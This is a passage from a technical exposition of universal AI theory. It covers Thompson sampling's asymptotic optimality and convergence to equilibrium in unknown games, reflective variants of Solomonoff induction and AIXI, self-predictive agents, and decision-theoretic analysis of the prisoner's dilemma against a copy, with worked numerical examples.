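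### What it means to learn to act well

A strategy's shortfall after any history is the value of the best possible strategy from that point on minus the value of the strategy itself, both in the true environment. A strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean for a class of environments if its expected shortfall tends to zero over time in every environment in the class.

The shortfall is never negative, so if its expected value is small, a large shortfall is unlikely. For example, if the expected shortfall is 0.001, the probability that it exceeds 0.1 is at most 1/100.

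An agent can't achieve this by trying an unfamiliar action once and giving up. A reward may lie at the end of a long sequence of actions, and it may become available only after the agent has looked for it. So the agent has to keep exploring forever, each time for long enough to find anything that would matter to it.

That length of time is the effective horizon. For a tolerance ε, it is the number of periods after which the remaining rewards carry at most a fraction ε of the total discounted weight. At a tolerance of 1%, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon from 44 periods to 459.

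### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a simple method of exploration in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown success rates. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapt it to any countable class of environments:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current posterior probabilities.
2. Follow the optimal strategy for that environment for one effective horizon.
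3. Update the posterior on everything seen so far, and repeat.

The tolerance that defines the horizon shrinks towards zero as time passes, so the agent follows each draw for longer and longer.

A Bayesian agent chooses the action that is best on average over all the environments it considers possible, while a Thompson sampler draws one of those environments and acts as if it were the true one. Suppose the second player in the matching pennies example, with the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.1, uses Thompson sampling. About ten draws in eleven produce the environment that punishes deviation, so the player shows heads. The other draws come from the ordinary mixture, which includes environments where deviating earns a higher reward. When the player draws one of these and shows tails against heads, it wins. This outcome had probability zero in the punishing environment, so the player rules that environment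 out for good.

To see why the method explores enough in general, we can sort the environments the agent might draw into three groups:

- In some environments, the optimal strategy is also nearly optimal in the true environment. Drawing one of these costs the agent almost nothing.
- Others promise more than the true environment can deliver. When the agent follows their optimal strategies, its rewards are lower than they predict, and they lose probability.
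- The rest promise less than the true environment offers. Following their optimal strategies may not reveal the error, but when the agent draws from the first group, its rewards are higher than these environments predict, and they lose probability too.

The true environment belongs to the first group, and its posterior probability almost surely does not fall to zero. The agent therefore keeps drawing from this group, and the other two groups eventually lose their posterior probability.

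This argument works best when environments are deterministic. In random environments, bad luck can make a good strategy look bad, so Leike and Lattimore's proof uses a different argument. Once the posterior has almost stopped changing, the agent's experience no longer distinguishes between the environments that remain plausible, so these environments must assign nearly the same probabilities to the results of the agent's behaviour. The agent follows the optimal strategy for each of these environments with a probability that stays above zero, so they must also assign nearly the same probabilities to the results of those strategies.

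Let m be the true environment and r the one drawn, with optimal strategies s_m and s_r, and let V_m(s) be the value of strategy s in m. Then

V_m(s_m) ≈ V_r(s_m) ≤ V_r(s_r) ≈ V_m(s_r).

The two approximations hold because the environments agree about both strategies, and the inequality holds because s_r is optimal in r. So the agent's strategy is nearly optimal in the true environment.

### Convergence in unknown games

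The theorem about games follows quickly from this result about a single agent. If a machine with the reflective oracle can compute the game and every player's strategy, then each player's subjective environment belongs to the reflective class. If the strategies are also asymptotically optimal in mean for that class, each player learns to act well against the others, even though all are learning at the same time.

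Leike and colleagues conclude that for every ε above zero, the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to one. Because there are finitely many players, the probability that all of them play ε-best responses at once also tends to one. A machine with the oracle can run Thompson sampling over the reflective class, and if the oracle is limit-computable, so are the resulting strategies.

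This covers every computable game with finitely many players, actions and observations, including a single endless interaction that never repeats. Wyeth and colleagues emphasize that the players may not know at the start whether they have opponents, or how many. Each player's prior is over programs that produce observations and rewards, and some of these programs contain other players. A player who knows more can instead use a prior over games and opponents' strategies, and that prior can allow for collusion between the opponents. The players can have different discount factors and begin their horizons at different times.

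In matching pennies, the theorem rules out the pattern that the dogmatic players got stuck in. Each player can secure an expected value of 1/2 by tossing a coin, so an ε-best response is worth more than 1/2 − ε. If the players discount the same way, their values sum to 1, so neither can expect more than 1/2 + ε. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that both players will randomize almost evenly most of the time, because otherwise one could exploit the other.

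This conclusion is stronger than Kalai and Lehrer's in one respect. Theirs guarantees only that play looks like that of an ε-equilibrium, whereas here the strategies themselves become ε-best responses to what the others would actually do, at the histories the players reach. It is weaker in another respect, because Kalai and Lehrer's players almost surely reach a time after which their play stays close to equilibrium, while Thompson samplers may keep lapsing, though more and more rarely.

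Leike and Lattimore's paper gives an example of such lapses. A safe action pays 1/2 in every period, and a better reward may become available at any time at the end of a two-step detour. If it never becomes available, the agent can rule out each opening date only after that date has passed, so it always has more dates to test and takes the detour infinitely often. After the first step of each detour, turning back would be better, but the agent carries on because it is still following its draw. With a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall at that moment is at least 0.045. This is compatible with the theorem because the probability that the agent is on a detour at a given time tends to zero.

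### What the theorem requires and leaves open

A Thompson sampler has to draw an environment, so its prior weights must add up to exactly 1. The usual weights based on description length, 2^-K, add up to less. If they added up to 0.8, the first draw would fail to produce an environment one time in five, and the player could not continue. A Bayesian player can avoid this by letting the oracle complete its mixture, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that this doesn't help a Thompson sampler, which needs the weights of the individual environments. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the results might not add up to 1.

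Their version of the theorem therefore assumes a normalized prior whose weights a program can compute to any precision. Giving the nth machine on the list a weight of 2^-n satisfies this assumption, although environments with short descriptions may get little weight if they come late in the list.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. In known games, the weight of an opponent's strategy limits the expected number of bad forecasts. No similar limit applies here, because the player must not only forecast well but also happen to draw an environment that leads it to test the right actions. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such a large class of environments.

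The guarantees also do not cover histories that the players never reach. Thompson sampling tries strategies that are optimal in some plausible environment, so a player may never learn what other strategies would lead to. The resulting equilibrium may depend on untested empty threats, so it need not be subgame perfect. Players who know each other's strategies can compute an equilibrium that is.

### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

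Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 in every period. A player believes that a second action leads to a reward of 0 forever with probability 99% and a reward of 1 forever with probability 1%. A Bayesian player values the second action at 0.01 and never takes it. A Thompson sampler takes it with probability 1/100 in each horizon. This probability stays the same until the sampler first takes the action, because it learns nothing about the action before then. The probability that it has taken the action is 63% after 100 horizons and above 99% after 500.

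If the player's fear was justified, it now gets nothing forever, but it has still succeeded by the definition of asymptotic optimality. The definition compares the agent's strategy only with what is still possible, and in a trap every action is equally bad, so every action is optimal. Any strategy that is asymptotically optimal for a class containing both environments must eventually take this risk, since it would otherwise fail in the environment where the second action is good. Leike and colleagues write that the agent has to explore all the traps because "they might contain hidden treasure".

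A different measure, regret, is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best strategy from the start, so it includes the reward lost to a trap. No strategy can keep regret low in every environment. If one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, the agent may have no way to tell which is which. Whichever action it takes first then leads to 0 forever in one of the two possible environments.

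Leike and Lattimore's paper therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable. In a recoverable environment, a player who acts badly for a long time and then switches to the optimal strategy does almost as well from then on as a player who acted optimally throughout. Under this assumption and some conditions on discounting, a Thompson sampler's average regret per period tends to zero. But with a constant discount factor, the assumption is very strong, because the environment must allow faster and faster recovery as time passes.

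Games can easily violate it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who plays grim trigger is a trap, because a player who defects once to see what happens permanently loses the benefits of cooperation.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even without traps. In an example adapted from the same paper, one slot machine always pays 0.95, one of 100 others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian player with a discount factor of 0.9 uses the first machine forever. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 of the others on average before it finds the best one. If it stays with each for a horizon of 44 periods, it goes about 2,200 periods with no reward. After that it earns only 0.05 more per period than the Bayesian player, so even without discounting it needs about 42,000 periods to make up the loss.

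A player can make such exploration rarer without giving up the guarantee. The completed Bayesian mixture is an environment in the reflective class, so the player can give it a high prior probability, such as 0.99. The player then behaves like an ordinary Bayesian in most horizons and explores in the others. This delays the losses from exploration, but the player still eventually tests the traps.

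In games with more structure, players might not have to sacrifice whole horizons. Under suitable assumptions, a gentler form of exploration might be enough, and it might be possible to prove convergence to a subgame perfect equilibrium. One could even aim for a proper equilibrium, which must survive small mistakes when players make mistakes that lose more payoff much less often than mistakes that lose less.

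BayesExp, an alternative from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, partly solves the problem. It sets aside periods for maximizing its expected information gain, and it learns to predict even the results of strategies it doesn't follow. But it is no safer, because, as Leike and Hutter note, it has to take actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Its guarantee also concerns the average shortfall over time, while the convergence theorem for games requires the expected shortfall at each time to tend to zero.

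More recent work still relies on Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues use it for their result on unknown games, which has the same conclusion as the 2016 theorem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends it as a remedy for dogmatic priors.

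## Predictors that are part of the world they predict

The learners in the last three sections are related to two older ideal reasoners. Solomonoff induction predicts sequences, and AIXI uses similar predictions to choose actions. In its original form, each treats as possible worlds only programs that are too weak to run it, so it cannot consider a world that contains a copy of itself.

### Why the original predictor falls outside its own class

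Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. As Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), one way to define it is to feed coin flips to a universal machine that writes out bits as it reads them. The probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with it. A given 10-bit program has one chance in 1,024 of coming up and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so short programs contribute the most probability.

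The method is best known for this preference for short programs, but Sterkenburg argues that the predictor's success provably follows from its dominance over the other hypotheses, and that it isn't clear what simplicity adds. The reflective version of the predictor also has this dominance.

In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued, against Rudolf Carnap's program of inductive logic, that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, the diagonal sequence described earlier is a computable pattern it never detects, because the sequence always continues with the bit the predictor considers less likely. Levin's framework relaxes computability to approximation from below. The mixture's probabilities for whole strings meet this weaker requirement, but its forecasts for the next bit don't.

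Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. It could then also write a sequence that starts with a run of ones. Since the predictor learns every computable sequence, it eventually gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, and the program can detect this after finitely many steps. The program then writes a 0, goes back to writing ones until the probability of a 1 is above 1/2 again, writes another 0, and continues this way forever. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor gives infinitely many of its zeros a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence.

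The mixture is one of its own hypotheses, but the other hypotheses can't in general react to its forecasts.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, acts optimally for a mixture of this kind over environments. After each history, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it acts optimally from then on. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit-computable. One difficulty is that when two actions are equally good, a program's estimates of their values may keep changing order forever. A version that only has to come within ε of the optimum can settle on either action, and Leike and Hutter show that this version is limit-computable.

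*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. The environments in AIXI's mixture can't compute AIXI's actions, so AIXI can't accurately model a game against another AIXI. MIRI gave this failure as a reason for developing the reflective versions.

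### Hypotheses that contain the predictor

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces the ordinary programs with machines that share a reflective oracle. Each machine M takes the bits so far and outputs the next one. Some machines never halt, so the predictor replaces M with a procedure that halts with probability one. This procedure samples from M's completed probabilities using a binary search much like the one described earlier.

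To forecast the bit after a string x, the predictor draws one of these procedures at random. It accepts the draw with a probability equal to the procedure's own probability of producing x, and otherwise draws again. It then outputs the accepted procedure's next bit. This carries out Bayes' rule by sampling. For example, suppose "always 1" and a fair coin are equally likely draws and x is 111. The predictor accepts "always 1" whenever it is drawn, but accepts the fair coin with probability 1/8. The accepted procedure is therefore "always 1" with probability 8/9, so the predictor outputs a 1 with probability 17/18.

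Every step of the predictor uses only coin flips and oracle calls, so the predictor is itself one of the machines from which it draws its hypotheses. A hypothesis can therefore describe a world that runs the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts, like the opponent described earlier. The three researchers note that anyone could do this to a real forecaster. The reflective predictor still learns to forecast this world, and its probability for a 1 approaches one half.

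The same change produces a reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. If it learns that it is in such a world, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. But with a dogmatic prior, it may never explore enough to learn what other actions would lead to.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. With a limit-computable oracle, a program can approximate reflective AIXI's behaviour better and better the longer it runs, which nobody has shown for the original AIXI. But they see a serious limitation in reflective AIXI's unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat the prospect of improving its own program.

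Sterkenburg's objection to approximating the ordinary Solomonoff predictor also applies here. Anyone using the approximation must eventually stop and act on the current guess. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting forecasts are computable, so by Putnam's argument they can't be universal.

### What a 100-bit hypothesis can gain

Kusum shows what a predictor gains when other hypotheses can use its forecasts. Kusum measures forecasts by their log loss. If a forecaster assigns probability p to the bit that actually comes next, its loss is −ln p, in units called nats. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of 1/2 and 0.11 nats for a probability of 0.9. The total loss over a sequence is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence.

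Suppose a hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, so that its weight is 2^-100. By dominance, the predictor gives every string at least 2^-100 times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Taking logarithms,

predictor's total loss − hypothesis's total loss ≤ 100 ln 2 ≈ 69.3 nats.

This holds for every sequence and every length. If the hypothesis predicts each bit with certainty and is always right, its loss is zero, so the predictor can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times.

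Kusum extends this bound to hypotheses that use the predictor's forecasts. "Copy the predictor, but never go above 0.9" has a short description if the forecasts are given, even though no program can compute them. Turning such a description into a machine with the oracle adds the same number of bits for every hypothesis. A hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe this way can therefore outperform the predictor by at most about 69 nats, plus a constant.

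### Models that describe only part of the world

An incomplete model can still be useful. For instance, it may give the probability of each label for a given input without specifying how the inputs arise. Kusum represents an incomplete model by two computable functions, which set, after each history, a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1. Where the model imposes no restriction, the limits are 0 and 1. Many processes fit the same model, and some of them are uncomputable.

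Let d_t be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the permitted range, which is zero if the forecast is inside. Kusum proves that for every process that fits the model,

2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where E is the expected value under that process, K is the number of bits needed to describe the limits, and C is a constant. The distances therefore tend to zero with probability 1. If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 3,470, however long the sequence continues.

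The proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself. The correction moves any forecast outside the permitted range to the nearest limit and leaves the others alone. Suppose the range is 0.6 to 0.8 and the predictor's forecast is 0.5, so the corrected forecast is 0.6. If the true probability is 0.6, the correction reduces the expected loss by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020 nats,

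and if the true probability is higher, it saves more. In general, moving a forecast by a distance d saves at least 2d² nats on average, whatever the true probability within the range. But the corrected version belongs to the reflective class, and dominance limits its total advantage over the predictor. With K + C at 100, the limit is 69.3 nats, enough for about 3,470 savings of 0.02.

In a 2017 paper, Kosoy had already constructed a forecaster that converges to more general incomplete models than those Kusum's theorem covers. But Kusum's theorem applies to the reflective Solomonoff predictor itself and limits its total error.

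The theorem extends to events that involve the next m bits, such as "at least one of the next three bits is a 1". The proof cuts the sequence into blocks of m bits and corrects the event's probability at the start of each block. It repeats this for each of the m places where the first block could start, which makes the bound roughly m times as large.

### Rules that determine only some of the bits

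If a rule determines certain bits exactly, the two limits are the same at those positions. In the earlier example, each even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits may follow no computable rule.

The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn even this rule. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence that obeys the rule and whose odd bits are chosen using the predictor's own forecasts. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. The projection argument doesn't help here because the corrected predictor would have to copy the ordinary predictor's forecasts for the odd bits, and a program can't in general approximate the result from below. The corrected predictor may therefore lie outside the class, in which case dominance doesn't limit its advantage.

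Wyeth and Hutter study this failure in an agent that uses Solomonoff's distribution to model its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Even in a world where each observation copies the last action, some sequences of actions prevent the agent from reliably learning the copying rule. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would choose them itself.

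Rescaling the ordinary predictor's forecasts to add up to one fixes the failure for rules that determine a bit exactly. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane left open whether this also works for rules that determine only a bit's probability, such as "each even bit repeats the previous bit with probability 0.9".

Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns both kinds of rule. For exact rules, it succeeds on every sequence that obeys the rule, even if an opponent with the same oracle picks the remaining bits to confuse it. For probabilistic rules, it succeeds with probability 1. The question about the ordinary predictor is still open.

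### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster is certain its own forecasts will be calibrated, though it may be wrong about the actual sequence. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, provided it makes enough forecasts in the relevant range.

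To see why, suppose that a 1 follows only 60% of the forecasts near 0.7. A revised hypothesis could lower each of these forecasts to 0.69 and leave the others unchanged. This would reduce the log loss by about 0.0045 nats per revised forecast on average. If describing the revision takes 100 bits, including the constant, the total reduction can't exceed 69.3 nats. The frequency therefore can't still be 60% after more than about 15,500 such forecasts.

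The revision can't apply only to forecasts of exactly 0.7, because a machine with the oracle can't recognize exact values. Kusum instead gives each forecast a weight that falls gradually to zero at the ends of a range, such as 0.65 to 0.75. If the total weight grows without limit, the difference between the weighted frequency of ones and the weighted average forecast tends to zero.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without learning the pattern in a sequence. On 010101…, for example, a forecaster that gives every bit a probability of one half of being 1 is perfectly calibrated. The reflective predictor is calibrated and also learns the pattern, because its class contains every computable sequence.

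### What the forecasts contain

A program can compute every hypothesis in the reflective class from the forecasts of Kusum's modified predictor, described earlier. Kusum shows that dominance alone doesn't ensure this. Given any predictor that assigns every string a positive probability, Kusum constructs a second predictor whose probabilities are always between half and twice those of the first, but which no program can compute from the first. The construction doubles or halves the odds of a 1 after the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on, according to the bits of a sequence that no program can compute from the first predictor. A program that could compute the second predictor from the first could recover this sequence by comparing the two.

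With the modified predictor, a description of a hypothesis based on the predictor's forecasts is as short, up to a constant, as one based on a machine that uses the oracle. The forecasts can therefore replace the oracle in specifying hypotheses. But an observer can't recover all the necessary forecasts by watching the predictor, because some are about histories that never occur.

Kusum leaves open whether the forecasts of every dominant predictor in the reflective class are enough to compute the whole class. The second predictor in the construction above may lie outside the class, so it doesn't answer this question.

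### An agent that predicts its own actions

Kusum's predictor only observes a sequence, but an agent also has to choose actions. AIXI does this by planning, which means finding the best continuation after every possible observation. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that replaces most of this planning with forecasts of its own behaviour.

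Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One, ξ, covers the environments it might be in, and the other, ζ, covers the strategies it might be following. It updates both after every step and treats its own past actions as evidence about its strategy. After a history h, it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = the expected discounted reward under ξ from taking a after h and then acting as ζ predicts.

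AIXI's formula uses optimal future actions, whereas Self-AIXI's uses the actions that ζ predicts. Suppose an action leads to a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. AIXI values the action at 1, because it will choose correctly. If Self-AIXI gives itself an 80% chance of choosing correctly, it values the action at 0.8. When it reaches the choice, it takes the reward of 1, and this choice updates ζ. Self-AIXI can improve over time in this way, although it optimizes only one step at a time.

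Game-playing programs such as MuZero similarly train a network to predict the good moves their search procedures find. Catt and colleagues also compared small computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

The self-model can become accurate only if ζ covers the agent's actual strategy. This is a grain-of-truth condition applied to the agent itself, and Catt and colleagues left constructing a suitable class to future work. Adding the agent's strategy to the mixture doesn't solve the problem, because this changes ζ, and the strategy depends on ζ.

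Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective classes solve this problem. They take ζ to be the dominant mixture over strategies described earlier, and ξ to be its counterpart for environments. A machine with the oracle can estimate Q and choose between actions using the same queries as before, so Self-AIXI's strategy belongs to the reflective class. Since ζ dominates this strategy, the agent's forecasts of its own actual behaviour converge to the truth.

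The assumption of a shared oracle is easier to defend here than in a game. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it makes sense for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its surroundings. The actual environment doesn't need to use an oracle, as long as it is in the reflective class.

They also correct a formula in the 2023 paper. The formula doesn't update the agent's beliefs about its own strategy based on the action it is considering. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 90% to a strategy that never takes a certain risk and would handle it badly if it did, and 10% to one that takes the risk and handles it well. If the agent takes the risk, it must be following the second strategy, so it should expect to handle the risk well. The uncorrected formula gives that outcome a probability of only 10%.

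### The gap in the convergence proof

Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which limits its expected shortfall after a single departure from its usual behaviour. The shortfall is the best possible value minus the value of the agent's predicted behaviour. After the worst single action, the expected shortfall must be less than 1/γ times the expected shortfall after the agent's usual action, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, it can be at most about 11% larger.

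They conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic classes. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has proved that it holds for any combination of strategies and environments. Their reflective construction doesn't address it.

A small example shows what can go wrong. In each round, a safe action pays 0.6, while a risky action leads to a second choice, where left pays 1 and right pays nothing. The agent knows these rules, and its self-model includes its actual strategy and two others. Those two have equal weight, and each takes the risky action in one round out of a thousand. When they do, one always goes left and the other always goes right.

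Suppose the agent's actual strategy is to play safe in every round. That strategy never takes the risky action, so only the other two affect the agent's estimate of what the action is worth. The agent gives itself an even chance of going left and values the risk at about 0.5, so it plays safe, as we assumed. If it took the risk, it would go left and earn 1, but it never learns this about itself. AIXI would earn 1 in every round.

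*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) closes the gap for a version of Self-AIXI that explores by taking a random action with a small probability τ at each step. In the example, such an agent would sometimes take the risk, observe itself going left, and learn that the risk is worthwhile.

Their proof relies on an exploring agent having some chance of taking any short sequence of actions. With two actions and τ = 0.1, each action always has a probability of at least 0.05, so any particular sequence of three actions has a probability of at least 1 in 8,000. If the agent's overall forecasts become accurate enough, its forecasts for each of these sequences must too. Discounting makes much longer departures unimportant, so the proof doesn't need the off-policy condition.

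If both mixtures contain a grain of truth, then with probability 1 the exploring agent's strategy eventually comes within some ε of optimal and stays there. ε depends on how often the agent explores. With a discount factor of 0.9 and τ = 0.001, the proof bounds the long-run shortfall at about 0.02. Reflective oracles can supply the grain of truth, because a strategy in the reflective class stays in that class when occasional random actions are added. But constant exploration leads the agent into traps, and the result doesn't cover the original Self-AIXI, which never explores.

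Kim and Lee developed the technique for another agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It predicts only the total reward that will follow each action, which depends partly on its own later behaviour. AIQI therefore needs a grain of truth about itself as well, and a reflective oracle can again provide one. If several such agents play a game, then with probability 1, each always plays an ε-best response from some time on, for an ε fixed in advance, whereas Thompson samplers may keep occasionally playing worse responses.

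*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Self-AIXI models itself but doesn't treat itself as part of its environment. Its prior over its own strategy is independent of its prior over the environment, so what it learns about its strategy never changes its beliefs about other agents, even an opponent running the same program.

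## Whether the agents cooperate: the prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Agents that share a reflective oracle predict each other correctly, but this doesn't by itself make them cooperate, even when they run the same program and know it. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows why. The payoffs below are those of the earlier repeated game, divided by five to fit between 0 and 1.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
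|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| First defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

### Two oracle agents defect

Let 1 stand for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and let q be the probability that the other agent defects. Defecting earns 1 − 0.8q on average and cooperating earns 0.6 − 0.6q, so defecting is better by 0.4 − 0.2q. The machine E, which an agent asks the oracle about to compare its two actions, therefore outputs 1 with probability

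(0.4 − 0.2q + 1)/2 = 0.7 − 0.1q.

This is 0.7 if the other agent is certain to cooperate and 0.6 if it is certain to defect. It is always above one half, so a reflective oracle must answer 1 with certainty. Both agents predict each other perfectly and defect, so each gets 0.2, although each would get 0.6 if both cooperated.

A different reflective oracle would not make the agents cooperate. An oracle can select between equilibria only where some query can produce a tie, and E never produces one in the prisoner's dilemma. In HiLo, by contrast, a "cooperative oracle", selected because it gives the players better payoffs, would make both choose high.

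Correlating the players' actions doesn't make them cooperate either. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a device sends each player a private message before play, and each player does best by acting on it. Such a device helps in Richter's problem, where two partners get 100 each if they choose different options, but identical partners who randomize independently average only 16.8. If the device assigns each partner a different option, both get 100 every time and neither gains by disobeying. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate always gains at least 0.2 by defecting, whatever the message implies about the other player.

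### Where the defection comes from

The agents defect because the program C(a) replaces one agent's action with a and leaves the copy's oracle call unchanged, as causal decision theory recommends.

Suppose C instead replaces the actions of both copies. The agent then compares 0.2 for mutual defection with 0.6 for mutual cooperation, and E outputs 1 with probability (0.2 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.3. The oracle must answer 0, so both agents cooperate. Fallenstein and colleagues require only that C give the right result for the action the agent actually takes. Both versions of C meet this requirement here, since both copies act the same way with certainty.

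The second version of C fails when copies randomize, because it wrongly assumes that their choices always match. In Richter's problem, it compares 10 for both partners taking the first option with −1000 for both taking the second. Each partner would therefore always take the first option and get 10, when they could get 16.8 by randomizing independently.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, resembles the second version. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects that this requires reasoning about what would have happened if a deterministic algorithm had produced a different output, and nobody has yet defined such counterfactuals mathematically. The problem arises even if the opponent's program contains just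 one extra useless instruction, because its query is then about a different machine, and nothing in the world program marks it as a copy.

### What an action is evidence of

Evidential decision theory avoids these counterfactuals by using ordinary conditional probabilities. Let s be the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and t the probability that it cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 0.6s and defecting is worth 0.2 + 0.8t. For a perfect copy, s is 1 and t is 0, so cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting only 0.2. If an imperfect copy matches the agent's action with the same probability whichever action the agent takes, cooperating is better when that probability is above 5/7, or about 71%.

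With a reflective oracle, however, an agent's action may not be evidence about its copy's action. Suppose each agent defects with a probability x strictly between 0 and 1, and both know x. Their oracle calls are independent, so the answer one agent gets is not evidence about the answer the other gets. Both s and t are then 1 − x, and defecting is better by 0.4 − 0.2x, as in the causal calculation, so an agent that takes the better action would not randomize.

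If the agent never randomizes, one of its actions has probability zero. For an agent that is certain to cooperate, the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent defects is zero divided by zero. The usual definition of conditional probability leaves this undefined, so the agent can't compare its two actions.

One way to fill the gap is to suppose that both agents intend to cooperate but occasionally defect by mistake, and to let the probability of a mistake shrink to zero. If their mistakes are independent, an agent that defects should still expect the copy to cooperate, so defecting is worth 1 and mutual cooperation isn't stable. If they always make mistakes together, defecting is worth only 0.2, so cooperating is better.

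When two copies call the oracle independently, they also slip independently. With the correlated oracle from the 2015 workshop, copies that make the same query always receive the same answer, so they would slip together. An evidential agent could then cooperate with its copy, but a causal agent would still defect because it holds the copy's answer fixed when it compares its own actions.

### Agents that model themselves as part of the universe

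In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents are instead uncertain about their own strategies. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that produces both the agent's actions and everything it observes. The agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in after every observation and every action. To evaluate an action, it works out what it would expect after learning that it had taken that action.

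Suppose an agent thinks that it and its opponent each either always cooperate or always defect. It gives probability 1/2 to the two running the same program and 1/2 to their programs being independent, with cooperation and defection equally likely. The four possible universes then have these probabilities.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.375 | 0.125 |
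| Agent defects | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The opponent cooperates with probability 0.5 overall, but with probability 0.75 given that the agent cooperates and 0.25 given that it defects. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and defecting is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the agent cooperates. A causal agent with the same beliefs would use the overall probability of 0.5 in both calculations, value cooperating at 0.3 and defecting at 0.6, and defect.

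Neither player influences the other in any of these universes. The connection exists only in the agent's beliefs, because its action is evidence about which universe it is in. The paper describes such agents as acting as if their choices determined which universe they live in.

To keep the conditional probabilities defined, the paper requires a "grain of uncertainty": the agent's beliefs must give every finite history a positive probability. They can meet this requirement by including one universe where all actions and observations are random. As the agent learns its own strategy, the probability it gives to acting differently may approach zero but never reaches it.

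### Why a universal prior expects similar agents

The paper measures how strongly a prior connects an agent's strategy π with its environment ν, which includes the other agents, by

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π)w(ν))],

where w(π, ν) is the prior probability of the two together, and w(π) and w(ν) are their separate probabilities. In the example, the universe in which both players cooperate has a value of log₂(0.375/0.25), or about 0.58 bits. If the value is zero for every universe, the agent's actions are no evidence about its environment. It then behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, at least when every universe gives all histories positive probability.

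Priors based on description length always make some connections of this kind. Two unrelated programs of 100 bits each take about 200 bits to describe together. Two copies of one 100-bit program might take only 110 bits, enough to describe the program once and add an instruction to run it twice. The universe with two copies then gets about 2^90 times the weight it would have if the prior treated the programs as independent.

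*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any universal prior of this kind, there are strategies and environments with arbitrarily strong connections. A strategy and its environment need not be exact copies, since programs that share a complicated subroutine can also be much shorter to describe together than separately.

An agent can use such similarities to predict other agents in situations it has never seen. In the example with 100-bit programs, using them lowers the standard bound on total log loss from about 139 nats to about 76. Both figures are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller. But predictions that use the similarities are at least as good as predictions that ignore them, when averaged over universes drawn from the agent's own prior.

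### Copies that learn to cooperate

The conditions for cooperation are clearest in the paper's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0. The players care only about the current round, so they have no reason to reward cooperation or punish defection later. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

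At the start, each player assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's strategy being an independent draw from the same distribution over deterministic strategies. The two are copies, but they have to learn this from how they play.

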